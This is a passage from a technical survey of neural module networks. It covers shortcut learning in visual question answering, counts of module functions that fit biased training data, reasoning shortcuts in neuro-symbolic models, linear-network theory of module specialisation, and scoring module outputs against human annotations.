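Skewed answers mainly affect the last module or the classifier. If the answer to "What colour is the snow?" is nearly always "white", the last stage can output "white" whenever it detects snow in the picture or, if it has access to the question, the word "snow". This also affects earlier modules, because once the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and little of it reaches `find`. A `find[snow]` that marks the sky may therefore never improve.

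### Shortcuts in questions about photographs

Real datasets contain many of these correlations. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for them systematically in VQA v2, a large dataset of questions about photographs. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm looked for combinations of words and objects that often went with the same answer. One rule it found predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. The rule applies to 667 training examples and is right for 98% of them.

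The search produced about 1.12 million rules. About 90% combine words with objects, so a test for biases in the questions alone will miss most of them. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) distinguishes the word "grass" in a question from grass in the image, since either can correlate with a particular answer. In an NMN, the word could influence the answer through the parametrization or the classifier, while the visible grass would do so through the image features.

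To see whether models rely on such rules, Dancette and colleagues collected 63,298 validation examples for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. UpDown, a model that attends to detected objects, scored 63.5% on the whole validation set and 33.9% on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, a pretrained transformer, fell from 67.8% to 39.2%. Counterexamples tend to have less common answers, which may be harder for other reasons, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. More direct evidence comes from 31 validation questions that contain "what", "this" and "sport" and are paired with images of a skateboard. Both models answered "skateboarding" every time, including on the four or so questions where this was wrong. However, Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it matched the models' answers so well, and with so many rules a few will match by chance.

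A test with rare answers doesn't necessarily exclude shortcuts either. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured whether models' answers depended on the parts of the image relevant to the question. On GQA-OOD, a test of questions with rare answers, the model UpDown answered 43.7% correctly. But 27.9 of those 43.7 percentage points came from questions where, by this measure, its answers did not properly depend on the relevant parts.

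UpDown and ViLBERT have no modules. Their results show that the correlations exist and that training on answers can produce models that use them, but an NMN's structure might still prevent it from using them.

### The argument that biased data leaves modules undetermined

The case against such protection has three premises:

1. Training penalizes a model only for wrong answers.
2. On biased data, more than one set of module functions gives all the right answers.
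3. The training loss is therefore the same for the intended set and for the others.

A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the modules perform their intended sub-tasks. Training on biased data might still produce the right modules if something other than the loss leads it to them.

End-task supervision, by definition, penalises a model only for wrong final answers, even if the model receives the gold program. If a researcher also labels the correct output of some modules, training can penalise errors in those outputs too.

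Whether several sets of functions fit the data depends on the dataset and on how the modules combine. In a small example, we can count these sets exactly.

### Counting the module functions that fit

Suppose every image shows one object, which is a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube or a blue sphere. Every question names a colour and a shape, such as "red cube?". The model has four modules, `red`, `blue`, `cube` and `sphere`, each of which outputs yes or no for the object. A fixed AND step then answers yes if both modules named in the question output yes, and no otherwise.

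A module's function is its list of outputs for the four object types, so each module has $2^4=16$ possible functions and the model has $16^4=65{,}536$ possible sets of functions. The sets that give only right answers can be counted one object type at a time, because the choice of outputs for one type does not restrict the choice for another. For each type, the four modules have 16 possible combinations of outputs, some or all of which give only right answers. The total is the product of the four counts of such combinations.

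If all four questions are asked about a red cube, the correct answer to "red cube?" requires a yes from both `red` and `cube`. Because `red` outputs yes, `sphere` must output no for "red sphere?" to be answered correctly. Because `cube` outputs yes, `blue` must output no for "blue cube?". Only one of the 16 combinations remains, and the same holds for the other three types. If the training images never show a type, all 16 combinations remain for it.

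Now suppose that training uses only two questions, "red cube?" and "blue sphere?". For a red cube, `red` and `cube` must still both output yes, but `blue` and `sphere` can output anything except two yeses, which leaves 3 acceptable combinations. For a red sphere, the answer to both questions is no, so each pair of modules has 3 acceptable combinations, for 9 in total.

| Images shown | Questions asked | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere | Sets that fit |
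|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four types | all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red cubes, blue spheres | all four | 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 256 |
| all four types | "red cube?", "blue sphere?" | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 729 |
| red cubes, blue spheres | "red cube?", "blue sphere?" | 3 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 2,304 |

When the images are biased, all 256 sets of modules that fit the training data are right about red cubes and blue spheres. Only their outputs for red spheres and blue cubes, which never appeared in training, are undetermined. When the questions are biased, modules can be wrong even about objects that appeared in training, no matter how often.

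For example, in one of the 729 sets, `red` and `blue` output yes for everything, `cube` outputs yes only for red cubes, and `sphere` outputs yes only for blue spheres. The model then answers both training questions correctly for every object. But when asked "red sphere?", it answers no for red spheres and yes for blue ones.

Comparing the modules' outputs with human annotations on images like those in the training set can reveal the effects of biased questions, but not those of biased images.

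The counts treat each combination as either present or absent, but most real correlations have exceptions. If a few blue cubes do appear in training, a model that gets them wrong no longer has as low a loss as the intended one. The difference may be tiny, though, because if exceptions make up 0.1% of the examples, correcting the modules improves training accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training may stop before the modules are corrected, or a large network may memorize the exceptions instead.

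### Can weight sharing, limited capacity or simplicity settle the matter?

Andreas and colleagues expected shared weights to push modules towards their intended roles, and the example partly supports this. If each of the four questions had its own pair of modules, then even with every image and every question in training, 27 pairs of functions would fit each question, and $27^4=531{,}441$ combinations would fit all four. Sharing four modules among the questions reduces this number to 1.

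However, "red cube?" and "blue sphere?" have no module in common. With only these two questions, sharing adds no constraint, so there are $27\times27 = 729$ sets, as in the table. Adding "red sphere?", which uses `red` from one question and `sphere` from the other, cuts the number of sets to 32. So weight sharing helps to the extent that the questions use each module with different partners. It adds no constraint for types of object that never appear.

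Modules have limited capacity and cannot compute every function, but several sets of module functions can still fit the training data. Suppose that a module can depend on at most one attribute. It then has only six possible functions: it can detect red, blue, cubes or spheres, or always output yes or no. With biased questions, the number of sets that fit falls from 729 to 4. In these four sets, `red` and `cube` either have their intended functions or have swapped them, and the same is true of `blue` and `sphere`, because the order of the inputs to an AND doesn't matter. With biased images, the number falls from 256 to 16. Each module can detect either its own attribute or the one correlated with it, so `red` can still detect cubes.

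Limited capacity therefore excludes modules that perform two sub-tasks at once, but not a module that performs a different sub-task of the same difficulty. A preference for simple functions, which many researchers believe gradient descent has, has the same limitation. If shape is easier to compute than colour from the image encoder's features, this preference favours a `red` module that detects shape instead of colour.

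Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, provide some evidence on simplicity. They trained models that first assign concepts to an image and then combine the concepts into an answer. In one task, a model had to report whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd or even. It could do this by recognizing both digits, but it needed only to record whether each was odd or even. Two of the models had a collapse score of 0.80, which corresponds to using only two of the ten digit concepts. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were 0.94 and 0.99 for the answers but 0.07 for the digits. Simplicity evidently favoured the unintended solution here. One model with a more flexible second stage showed almost no collapse, but its F1 score for the digits was still only 0.49.

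### How many more solutions there are when later modules also learn

The AND step in the example was fixed, but most NMNs also learn the modules that combine the outputs of others. Suppose the model learns this step as one of the 16 possible functions of two yes/no inputs, and uses the same function for every question. Then, even with all images and all questions in training, 4 solutions fit the data instead of 1. In the other three, `red` and `blue` have swapped functions, or `cube` and `sphere` have, or both pairs have, and the combining step corrects for the swap. The number of solutions rises to 1,024 with biased images, 4,488 with biased questions, and 43,008 with both.

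Bortolotti and colleagues found a similar increase in the odd-or-even task. For a version with only small digits, they counted 64 unintended solutions when the rule for combining the concepts was fixed, and about 100,000 when the model also had to learn the rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained models on a variant of CLEVR with two to four objects per image, in which a logical formula assigns each image to one of three classes. All the models reached an F1 score of 0.99 on the classes. On the concepts, they scored 0.25 when given the correct formula and at most 0.22 when they had to learn the rule, even though the learned concepts were matched to the true ones in the most favourable way before scoring. A three-way classification gives a model much less information than CLEVR's varied questions do, so these scores probably overstate the problem for an NMN.

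Correct early modules do not ensure correct later ones. In another experiment, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then record whether each digit is odd and subtract the second value from the first, which works for all the training pairs but fails for the missing ones. Without extra supervision, the F1 score for the answers was 0.99 on pairs like those in training and 0.01 on the missing ones. Labelling every digit during training raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the combining step could still rely on the order of the digits. When the researchers also trained that step on correct concepts, the score rose to 0.97.

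### Reasoning shortcuts and how researchers count them

Research on reasoning shortcuts, in which a neuro-symbolic model gets the training answers right with the wrong concepts, has produced a general version of this count. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the 2023 analysis by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, gives the number of concept assignments that fit:

$$N=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big]$$

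$g$ stands for the true concepts in an image, $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts that the model assigns to it, and $\beta$ for the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer. The term in brackets is 1 if $\alpha$ leads to the right answer for every combination of concepts in the data. The correct assignment always meets this condition, so $N$ is at least 1 and there are $N-1$ shortcuts. If the model must solve several tasks with the same concepts, $\alpha$ must satisfy the rule of each task.

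The counts for red and blue objects have the same form, where $g$ is the object type, $\alpha(g)$ is the list of the four modules' outputs, and each question is a task with its own rule. Biased images reduce the number of object types on which $\alpha$ must be right, and biased questions reduce the number of rules it must satisfy.

Shortcuts can exist without bias in the data. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an image shows two bits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if they differ. There are $4^4=256$ ways to assign a pair of bits to each of the four possible images. The answer 0 comes from two pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), and the model can assign either pair to each image whose answer is 0. The same holds for the answer 1. So $2^2\times2^2=16$ assignments give the correct answer for every image, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In general, if $M$ combinations of concepts can produce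 an answer, that answer multiplies the number of such assignments by $M^M$.

The architecture can rule out most of these shortcuts. If the model applies the same function to each bit separately, only four functions are possible. Two of them fit the training data, the correct one and a shortcut that swaps 0 and 1.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested whether models learn shortcuts when shortcuts are available. Three neuro-symbolic systems learned to add two handwritten digits from data that included every pair of digits. Depending on the system, 83% to 100% of the runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. No such run learned a shortcut when the models processed each digit separately.

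This protection disappeared when the models were trained on a biased set of only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. These pairs allow a model to exchange the meanings of the even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The models still processed each digit separately, but their F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.99 for the sums and below 0.01 for the digits. This experiment is the closest parallel to an NMN with biased training data, since an NMN also reuses the same weights and can still learn the wrong function from too few combinations.

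According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a model that treats its concepts as independent, as most do, settles on one of the concept assignments that fit the training data, even though no evidence favours it over the others. Confident concept predictions therefore do not show that the model has learned the right concepts rather than a shortcut.

### When shortcuts can be ruled out

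If $N=1$, only the correct assignment fits. A rule that gives a different answer for every combination of concepts ensures this. For two concepts that are each 0 or 1, $2C_1+C_2$ is such a rule, since each of its values 0, 1, 2 and 3 comes from one combination. The rule "at least one concept is 1" is not, since three combinations satisfy it. Most questions people ask about images are like this second rule. For example, many different scenes give the answer yes to a yes/no question about several objects.

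Less informative rules can be enough if the model processes each part of the input with the same function. Marconato and colleagues give the condition that, when all the concepts in an input are equal, the answer determines their value. Addition satisfies this condition because two digits of value $d$ have the sum $2d$. The rule that reports whether two bits differ does not, because (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0. If the condition holds, a low enough error on the answers implies a low error on the concepts, provided the training data contains the informative combinations. If training consists of just two sums, $4+5=9$ and $3+2=5$, a model can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

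$N$ counts only models that assign one definite set of concepts to each image, but a model might also divide its probability between several sets. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that ruling out shortcuts in the first kind of model also rules them out in the second, even if the model learns the combining step, as long as that step meets a condition called extremality. Under this condition, dividing probability between concepts that imply different answers never makes the model more certain of its answer. The proof also assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that training reaches the best possible fit.

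Checking whether a particular task allows shortcuts can be hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* considers models in which each symbol must stand for a different concept. If two concepts can be swapped without breaking any rule, a shortcut exists. But a shortcut can also exist when every such swap breaks a rule, because the rules may still allow three or more concepts to rotate. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For small tasks, a logic solver can search all the assignments of concepts to symbols. The software in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) instead estimates the number of shortcuts by converting the problem into a logical formula and approximately counting its solutions.

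A few concept labels can make a large difference. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), two digits sum to 10, so nine pairs are possible, from (1,9) to (9,1). One labelled image of each digit is enough to identify the right pair if the model recognizes other images of the same digit as similar. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised the F1 score for digits from 0.04 to 0.96 in a task with biased pairs.

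These guarantees do not transfer directly to NMNs, because most of them assume a known, fixed rule. However, an NMN's questions combine the same modules in many layouts, and each new combination works like an additional task that the modules have to solve. Nobody seems to have counted the solutions for an actual NMN, whose modules pass each other heat maps or feature tensors rather than single yes/no values.

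## What the mathematics of simple linear modules predicts

Several module functions can fit a biased dataset, and for most neural networks nobody can calculate in advance which one training will find. For linear networks, this is possible. A linear network only multiplies its input by matrices of weights, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network has. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) used linear networks to work out when a module learns to depend only on the features that its sub-task needs. They concluded that if a module also receives features that identify individual training examples, it will use them.

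### Shared features and identifying features

In the datasets of Jarvis and colleagues, every example has $n_x$ features, which they call compositional, with the value +1 or −1. Each of the $2^{n_x}$ possible combinations occurs exactly once. With $n_x=3$, the features could be size, shape and colour, which gives eight objects, from a large red square to a small blue circle. Each example also has $k_x$ identifying features, which take the value $r$ for that example and 0 for all others. An object's position is an identifying feature if no two objects share a position.

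The network has to output $n_y$ of the compositional features, along with $k_y$ labels unique to each example. It can output an object's colour by copying the colour feature, by memorizing each object's colour and looking it up through the identifying features, or by doing some of both. All three give the right output for every example in the dataset.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization in terms of rank, the number of independent directions in which data vary. Write $\Omega_x$ and $\Omega_y$ for the compositional inputs and outputs, and $X$ and $Y$ for all the inputs and outputs. A network generalizes systematically if it finds and learns a part of the dataset for which

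$$\operatorname{rank}E[\Omega_x\Omega_x^{\top}]<\operatorname{rank}E[XX^{\top}],\qquad \operatorname{rank}E[\Omega_y\Omega_x^{\top}]<\operatorname{rank}E[YX^{\top}].$$

With eight objects, the whole dataset has rank 8, because every object has a feature of its own. A module that relies on these identifying features therefore needs all eight examples. The compositional features alone have rank 3, so a module that uses only those can learn its task from three examples if no two are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects, 32 meet this condition, so three random examples are enough with a probability of 57%. Four random examples fail only if they form two pairs of opposites, so they are enough with a probability of 91%, and five are always enough.

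Jarvis and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation. A linear network trained on three of the eight examples generalized to the other five when it received only compositional features. When they added one identifying feature per example, with $r=2$, the network no longer generalized well, even though it only had to output compositional features.

### How quickly the network learns each pattern

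The main results concern networks with one hidden layer, $\hat y=W^2W^1x$, that start from small random weights and learn by gradient descent on the squared error. Such a network learns a set of patterns, called modes, each of which connects a particular combination of inputs to a particular combination of outputs. The strength $\pi_\alpha$ of mode $\alpha$ grows independently of the others:

$$\pi_\alpha(t)=\frac{\lambda_\alpha/\delta_\alpha}{1-\left(1-\dfrac{\lambda_\alpha}{\delta_\alpha\pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda_\alpha t/\tau}}$$

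Here $\lambda_\alpha$ measures how strongly the two combinations vary together in the data, and $\delta_\alpha$ how much the input combination varies by itself. $\pi_0$ is the strength at the start, and $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The strength follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at $\lambda_\alpha/\delta_\alpha$. For these datasets, only three final values are possible:

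$$\pi_1^*=\sqrt{\frac{k_yr^2+2^{n_x}}{k_xr^2+2^{n_x}}},\qquad \pi_2^*=\sqrt{\frac{k_yr^2}{k_xr^2+2^{n_x}}},\qquad \pi_3^*=\sqrt{\frac{k_y}{k_x}}$$

The table gives the results for $n_x=3$, $k_x=3$, $k_y=1$ and $r=1$, with one compositional output. It includes the time at which each mode reaches half its final strength if it starts at 0.001.

| Mode | Inputs it uses | Outputs it affects | $\lambda$ | Final strength | Time to half strength |
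|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | compositional and identifying | compositional and identifying | 1.24 | 0.90 | 2.7 τ |
| $\pi_2$ | compositional and identifying | identifying | 0.41 | 0.30 | 6.9 τ |
| $\pi_3$ | identifying | identifying | 0.22 | 0.58 | 14.7 τ |

Only $\pi_1$ affects the compositional output, and it uses both types of input. No mode computes colour from the colour feature alone.

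### Dense, partly split and fully split networks

A dense network, in which one hidden layer connects all inputs to all outputs, therefore never becomes systematic. As soon as $\pi_1$ is above zero, the network computes part of an object's colour from features that only identify the object. Jarvis and colleagues proved this for every dataset in the family. They also simulated four alternatives to gradient descent, which changed the speed of learning but led to the same mapping.

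Their equations also give the size of the effect. After training, the share of the colour output that comes from the colour feature is

$$\frac{2^{n_x}}{2^{n_x}+k_xr^2},$$

and the rest comes from the identifying features. In the example above, the shares are 8/11 and 3/11, or 0.73 and 0.27. An object with no familiar identifying features would therefore get a colour output of 0.73 instead of 1. This is a sizeable squared error, but the sign is still correct, so a later step that only asks "red or blue?" would get the right answer. Even if a red object carried the identifying features of a blue one, the output would be $0.73-0.27=0.45$ and still on the red side. With $r=2$, however, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the same object would come out as blue. The definition of systematicity treats these cases alike, but for an NMN the difference could decide the answer.

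One possible remedy is to split the network by output, so that one module produces the compositional outputs and another, with its own hidden layer, produces the identifying labels. Both still receive all the inputs. This removes the link between the two tasks, so progress on one no longer implies progress on the other. But the colour module still relies on the identifying features, and its final shares are again 8/11 and 3/11. If the designer leaves even one set of identifying labels with the compositional outputs, the link returns.

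The network is systematic when one module receives only compositional inputs and produces only compositional outputs, and the other module handles everything else. This complete split suffices almost by construction, since a module cannot use a feature it never receives. The more informative findings are that no partial split works in this setting and that gradient descent does not find the complete split by itself.

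Jarvis and colleagues describe the complete split as the strategy of NMNs, but this seems to overstate how separate the modules are. An NMN's modules share the same image features, so anything in the picture that reveals the answer can reach `find[red]`, as in the network that is split only by output.

### An experiment with three-digit numbers

To see whether the theory extends to nonlinear networks, Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side, so that each image showed a number from 0 to 999. A convolutional network had to label each image in two ways. Thirty outputs identified the three digits separately, and another thousand identified the full number. The thousand-way label is like an identifying label, because learning it for one number does little to help with another.

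They compared a dense network with one split into two parallel sets of convolutional layers, one for each type of label, each with half as many filters as the dense network. In the dense network, the training error on the separate digits could not approach zero until the error on whole numbers had fallen far enough. Its digit labels also generalized much worse to new images. The split network had almost no error on the digits in training or testing. It did worse on whole numbers, where its error stayed at about 40% of the initial value even on the training images, apparently because those layers no longer benefited from learning the digits.

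The experiment's results, averaged over ten runs, support the prediction that a memorization task harms a compositional task when the two share hidden layers. The experiment does not test whether the inputs must be split, because both networks received the whole image. Splitting the outputs was enough for the digits, probably because the images had no separate mark that identified the number, so the layers responsible for the digits could not rely on one.

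### From a Ferrari logo to red cars

Jarvis and colleagues use two imagined cases to illustrate what their theory would mean for CLEVR. If a Ferrari logo appeared in many images, a module for red would learn to use the logo and not specialize in colour. If images with red features were often labelled "car", the module would learn typical features of cars and look for those when asked to find a red ball. They add that a Ferrari module would be useful if every test image also contained a Ferrari, as with the car detector described earlier.

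The equations cover features like the logo, which identifies particular examples, but not the association between red and cars. Every combination of compositional features occurs equally often in these datasets, so an object's shape never helps to predict its colour, and the only shortcut is memorization. The networks are also linear, and each module is trained directly on its correct output, unlike in most NMNs.

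### Two correlated features

A small example illustrates what changes when the features are correlated. It is not a result from the papers on neural modules.

Let $x_1$ be an object's colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and $x_2$ its shape, +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. Both values of each feature are equally common, and the correlation between the features is $\rho$. At $\rho=0.9$, 95% of the objects are red cubes or blue spheres. The module should report the colour, and its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training minimizes half the mean squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and both weights start at zero:

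$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=(1-w_1)-\rho w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\rho(1-w_1)-w_2$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

$$\frac{d(w_1+w_2)}{dt}=(1+\rho)\big[1-(w_1+w_2)\big],\qquad \frac{d(w_1-w_2)}{dt}=(1-\rho)\big[1-(w_1-w_2)\big]$$

The sum of the weights is the module's output for a red cube, and the difference is its output for a red sphere. Both should reach 1, but the sum approaches 1 at the rate $1+\rho$ and the difference only at the rate $1-\rho$. Solving for the weights gives

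$$w_1=1-\tfrac12\big(e^{-(1-\rho)t}+e^{-(1+\rho)t}\big),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\big(e^{-(1-\rho)t}-e^{-(1+\rho)t}\big).$$

The table also gives the mean squared error on data with the training correlation and on balanced data, in which colour and shape are uncorrelated. Both errors are 1 before training.

| $\rho$ | $t$ | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Error, correlated data | Error, balanced data |
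|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.062 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0068 | 0.068 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | very long | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

At $t=1$, 94% of the training error is gone, but the module relies on shape almost as much as on colour, and 42% of the error on balanced data remains. The weight on shape peaks at 0.40 at about $t=1.6$ and then slowly returns to zero. A researcher who watched only the training error might well stop training long before the weight on shape gets close to zero.

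The correction takes longer when exceptions are rarer, because $1-\rho$ is twice the fraction of objects that break the pattern. If one object in a thousand is a red sphere or a blue cube, the module learns about these objects roughly a thousand times more slowly than about the others. If there are no such objects, $\rho=1$ and the difference between the weights never changes. Each weight then settles at one half, and the module outputs 0 for a red sphere.

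The two features have been equally strong so far, but an image encoder may well represent one more strongly than the other. Suppose that $\rho=1$ and that the shape feature takes the values ±2 instead of ±1. Gradient descent gives larger inputs larger weights, so shape now contributes 0.8 of the output and colour 0.2. The module's output for a red sphere is $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, which means "blue".

Noise can make the reliance on shape permanent even when exceptions are fairly common. Suppose again that $\rho=0.9$ and the features are equally strong, but the module receives the colour with random noise of variance 0.25, perhaps because of uneven lighting. The weights that minimize the training error are then 0.43 for colour and 0.51 for shape. Further training will not remove the shape weight, because using shape makes the module more accurate on such data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional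 Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression: relying on an irrelevant but correlated feature can improve accuracy as long as the test data have the same correlation.

### When one new example is enough

The two learning rates are a case of a more general rule, which *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) derives for linear models without hidden layers. The model's error shrinks exponentially along every direction that the training data constrain, and it shrinks faster where the constraint is stronger. Training doesn't move the model along any other direction. At $\rho=1$, the difference between the two weights is such an unconstrained direction, so it keeps its initial value.

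Rydel tested this on models that learn facts about how entities are related. Each entity has a position, and each relation is a displacement from one position to another. In one experiment, a step of relation $z$ should have equaled a step of $x$ followed by a step of $y$, but the training facts did not determine this. Rydel trained the models on these facts and then added a single fact that connected the two ends of a known path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, models without hidden layers got 77.4% of the withheld $z$ facts right, compared with 10.9% for identical models that continued training without the new fact. Models with three layers of weights got 100% right with the new fact and 2.6% without it.

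A red sphere would do the same in the colour example, because it is enough to make the difference between the weights matter. The data then determine the right solution, but given the learning rates, a module may take a long time to reach it. Rydel also shows that training can move the weights along unconstrained directions in models with several layers. Depth may therefore change which solution training reaches, but that solution still fits the data no better than the alternatives.

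The final solution thus depends on whether the exceptional combinations occur at all, while the strength of the correlation affects how long learning takes. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) makes a similar distinction for linear autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their own input) whose neurons cannot have negative activity and must use little energy. Whether each neuron comes to represent a single variable depends on how widely the combinations of values are spread, and the variables need not be statistically independent.

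The most detailed recent solution for shape and colour leaves correlation out. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied whether a network represents the difference between squares and circles in the same way for red objects as for blue ones. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel. At the end of training it is

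$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ compare the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape itself, in the inputs and the targets respectively. If either has no interaction, the directions end up parallel, and a classifier that has learned shape from red objects should also work well on blue ones. But the solution assumes equal numbers of all four combinations, so it does not predict what happens if most squares are red.

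### Do nonlinear networks behave in the same way?

Most real modules are nonlinear and can compute features that no weighted sum can express, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The correct answer is the XOR of two inputs, but a simpler linear feature is correlated with it. During training, the linear feature eventually suppresses the XOR feature. If the correlation is as strong as possible, the linear feature always dominates.

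Networks do not rely on the simple cue in every such task. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network on four examples that it could classify either by the XOR of two inputs or by a third input that was perfectly correlated with the answer. They varied the size $\Delta$ of the third input. The network used whichever solution it could learn faster, which was the third input when $\Delta$ was above $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$ and XOR when it was below. So the cue's strength mattered even though its correlation with the answer was always perfect, as with the stronger shape feature above.

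The same work gives a reason why networks may not divide themselves into separate modules. In a task where the correct output depended on both an object and a context, ReLU networks developed pathways that several contexts shared. Each pathway made some errors, which the others learned to cancel. Sharing pathways reduced the loss fastest, and networks shared more when contexts or hidden layers were added. These networks had no built-in modules, so the result does not apply directly to NMNs, but it shows that networks can develop shared pathways instead of specialized ones because sharing speeds up learning.

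In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) extended the theory to kernel models, which apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to the input and learn only a weighted sum of the result. These models represent combinations such as "red cube" as well as the separate features, and learning spreads the weights over both. For a new combination, the part of the output that depended on the familiar combinations is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and note that Jarvis and colleagues had analysed a related effect.

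In one of their tasks, a model had to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but training only included pairs with at least one zero. If $S$ is the relative strength with which the model represents each separate number, and $p$ is the number of values that occurred with every possible partner, the model multiplies the correct sum for a new pair by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

With $p=1$ and $S=0.4$, this factor is 2/3, so the model's answer to $3+4$ is about 4.7. With three such values, the factor rises to 0.86. Convolutional networks trained on images of digits also gave sums that were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the shortfall.

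A second task tested the effect of a correlation. Each input consisted of a context and two features, each of which indicated category 1 or 2. In one context the correct answer was the first feature's category, and in the other it was the second feature's. The hardest version of the task left out all training examples in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. In the remaining data, the context alone predicted two thirds of the answers, but this shortcut gave the wrong answer for every withheld example.

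The kernel models got either all of the withheld examples right or none, depending on how strongly they represented the different combinations. When Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld fewer combinations, so that the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, far more of the models generalized. They then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of the task. These networks did better than chance when the training data left out fewer combinations, but worse than chance on the hardest version.

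## Checking module outputs against human annotations

No theory predicts what the modules of a full-sized NMN will learn, so researchers must examine trained networks' outputs. Until 2020, they mostly looked at a few heat maps or, as with Stack-NMN, asked people to rate them. Subramanian and colleagues introduced a systematic way to measure the outputs. They marked the correct module outputs by hand for 536 sentences about photographs and 215 questions about text, then scored trained networks against these annotations. One network that received the correct programs was almost as accurate as a model without modules, but its modules' outputs barely resembled the annotations.

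### The two tasks

The photographs come from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model reads a sentence about a pair of pictures and decides whether it is true. For "two dogs are touching a food dish with their face", the gold program is

```
equal( count( with-relation[is touching](
         relocate[face]( find[dog] ),
         find[food dish] ) ),
       2 )
```

`find[dog]` should mark the dogs, `relocate[face]` should move from the dogs to their faces, and `with-relation` should keep only the faces that touch the dish.

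The modules work on 36 boxes that an object detector proposes in each photograph, rather than on a grid of cells. Each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. The features come from LXMERT, a pretrained transformer that processes the sentence and the boxes together. Modules such as `find` and `filter` have learned weights, while comparisons such as `equal` are fixed formulas. In both training and testing, the network receives the gold program, including the words that belong to each module.

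Subramanian and colleagues generated these programs automatically from step-by-step decompositions written by crowdworkers, which yielded programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples. A few of the programs are needlessly complicated. For example, the program for a brown dog with its tongue extended looks for a brown dog "with" the exposed tongue of a brown dog. The second half would be enough, so `with-relation` adds almost nothing and learns little from such an example.

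The text questions come from DROP, a dataset about paragraphs on football games and historical events. "Who threw the longest touchdown pass in the second half?" becomes

```
relocate[who threw]( find-max-num(
  filter[the second half]( find[touchdown pass] ) ) )
```

Most of these modules output a probability distribution over the words of the paragraph, whose features come from the language model BERT. The text network predicts its own programs, and some versions learn to do this from 4,000 training questions labelled with programs. But Subramanian and colleagues always supplied the gold program when they measured faithfulness.

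### How the scores work

For photographs, an annotator draws a box around each object that a module should mark. A proposed box matches an annotated one if their overlap exceeds 0.5, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A module marks a proposed box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5.

Precision is the fraction of marked boxes that match an annotated box, and recall is the fraction of annotated boxes that match a marked box. For example, if a photograph shows one dog and `find[dog]` marks four boxes, three around the dog and one around a chair, then precision is 3/4, recall is 1/1, and their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.86. Marking the same dog three times does not lower the score, which seems fair because detectors often propose several boxes for one object.

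The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even perfect modules could not reach an F1 of 1. Subramanian and colleagues calculated a maximum of 0.89.

For text, the score resembles a cross-entropy loss:

$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in s_i}p_j$$

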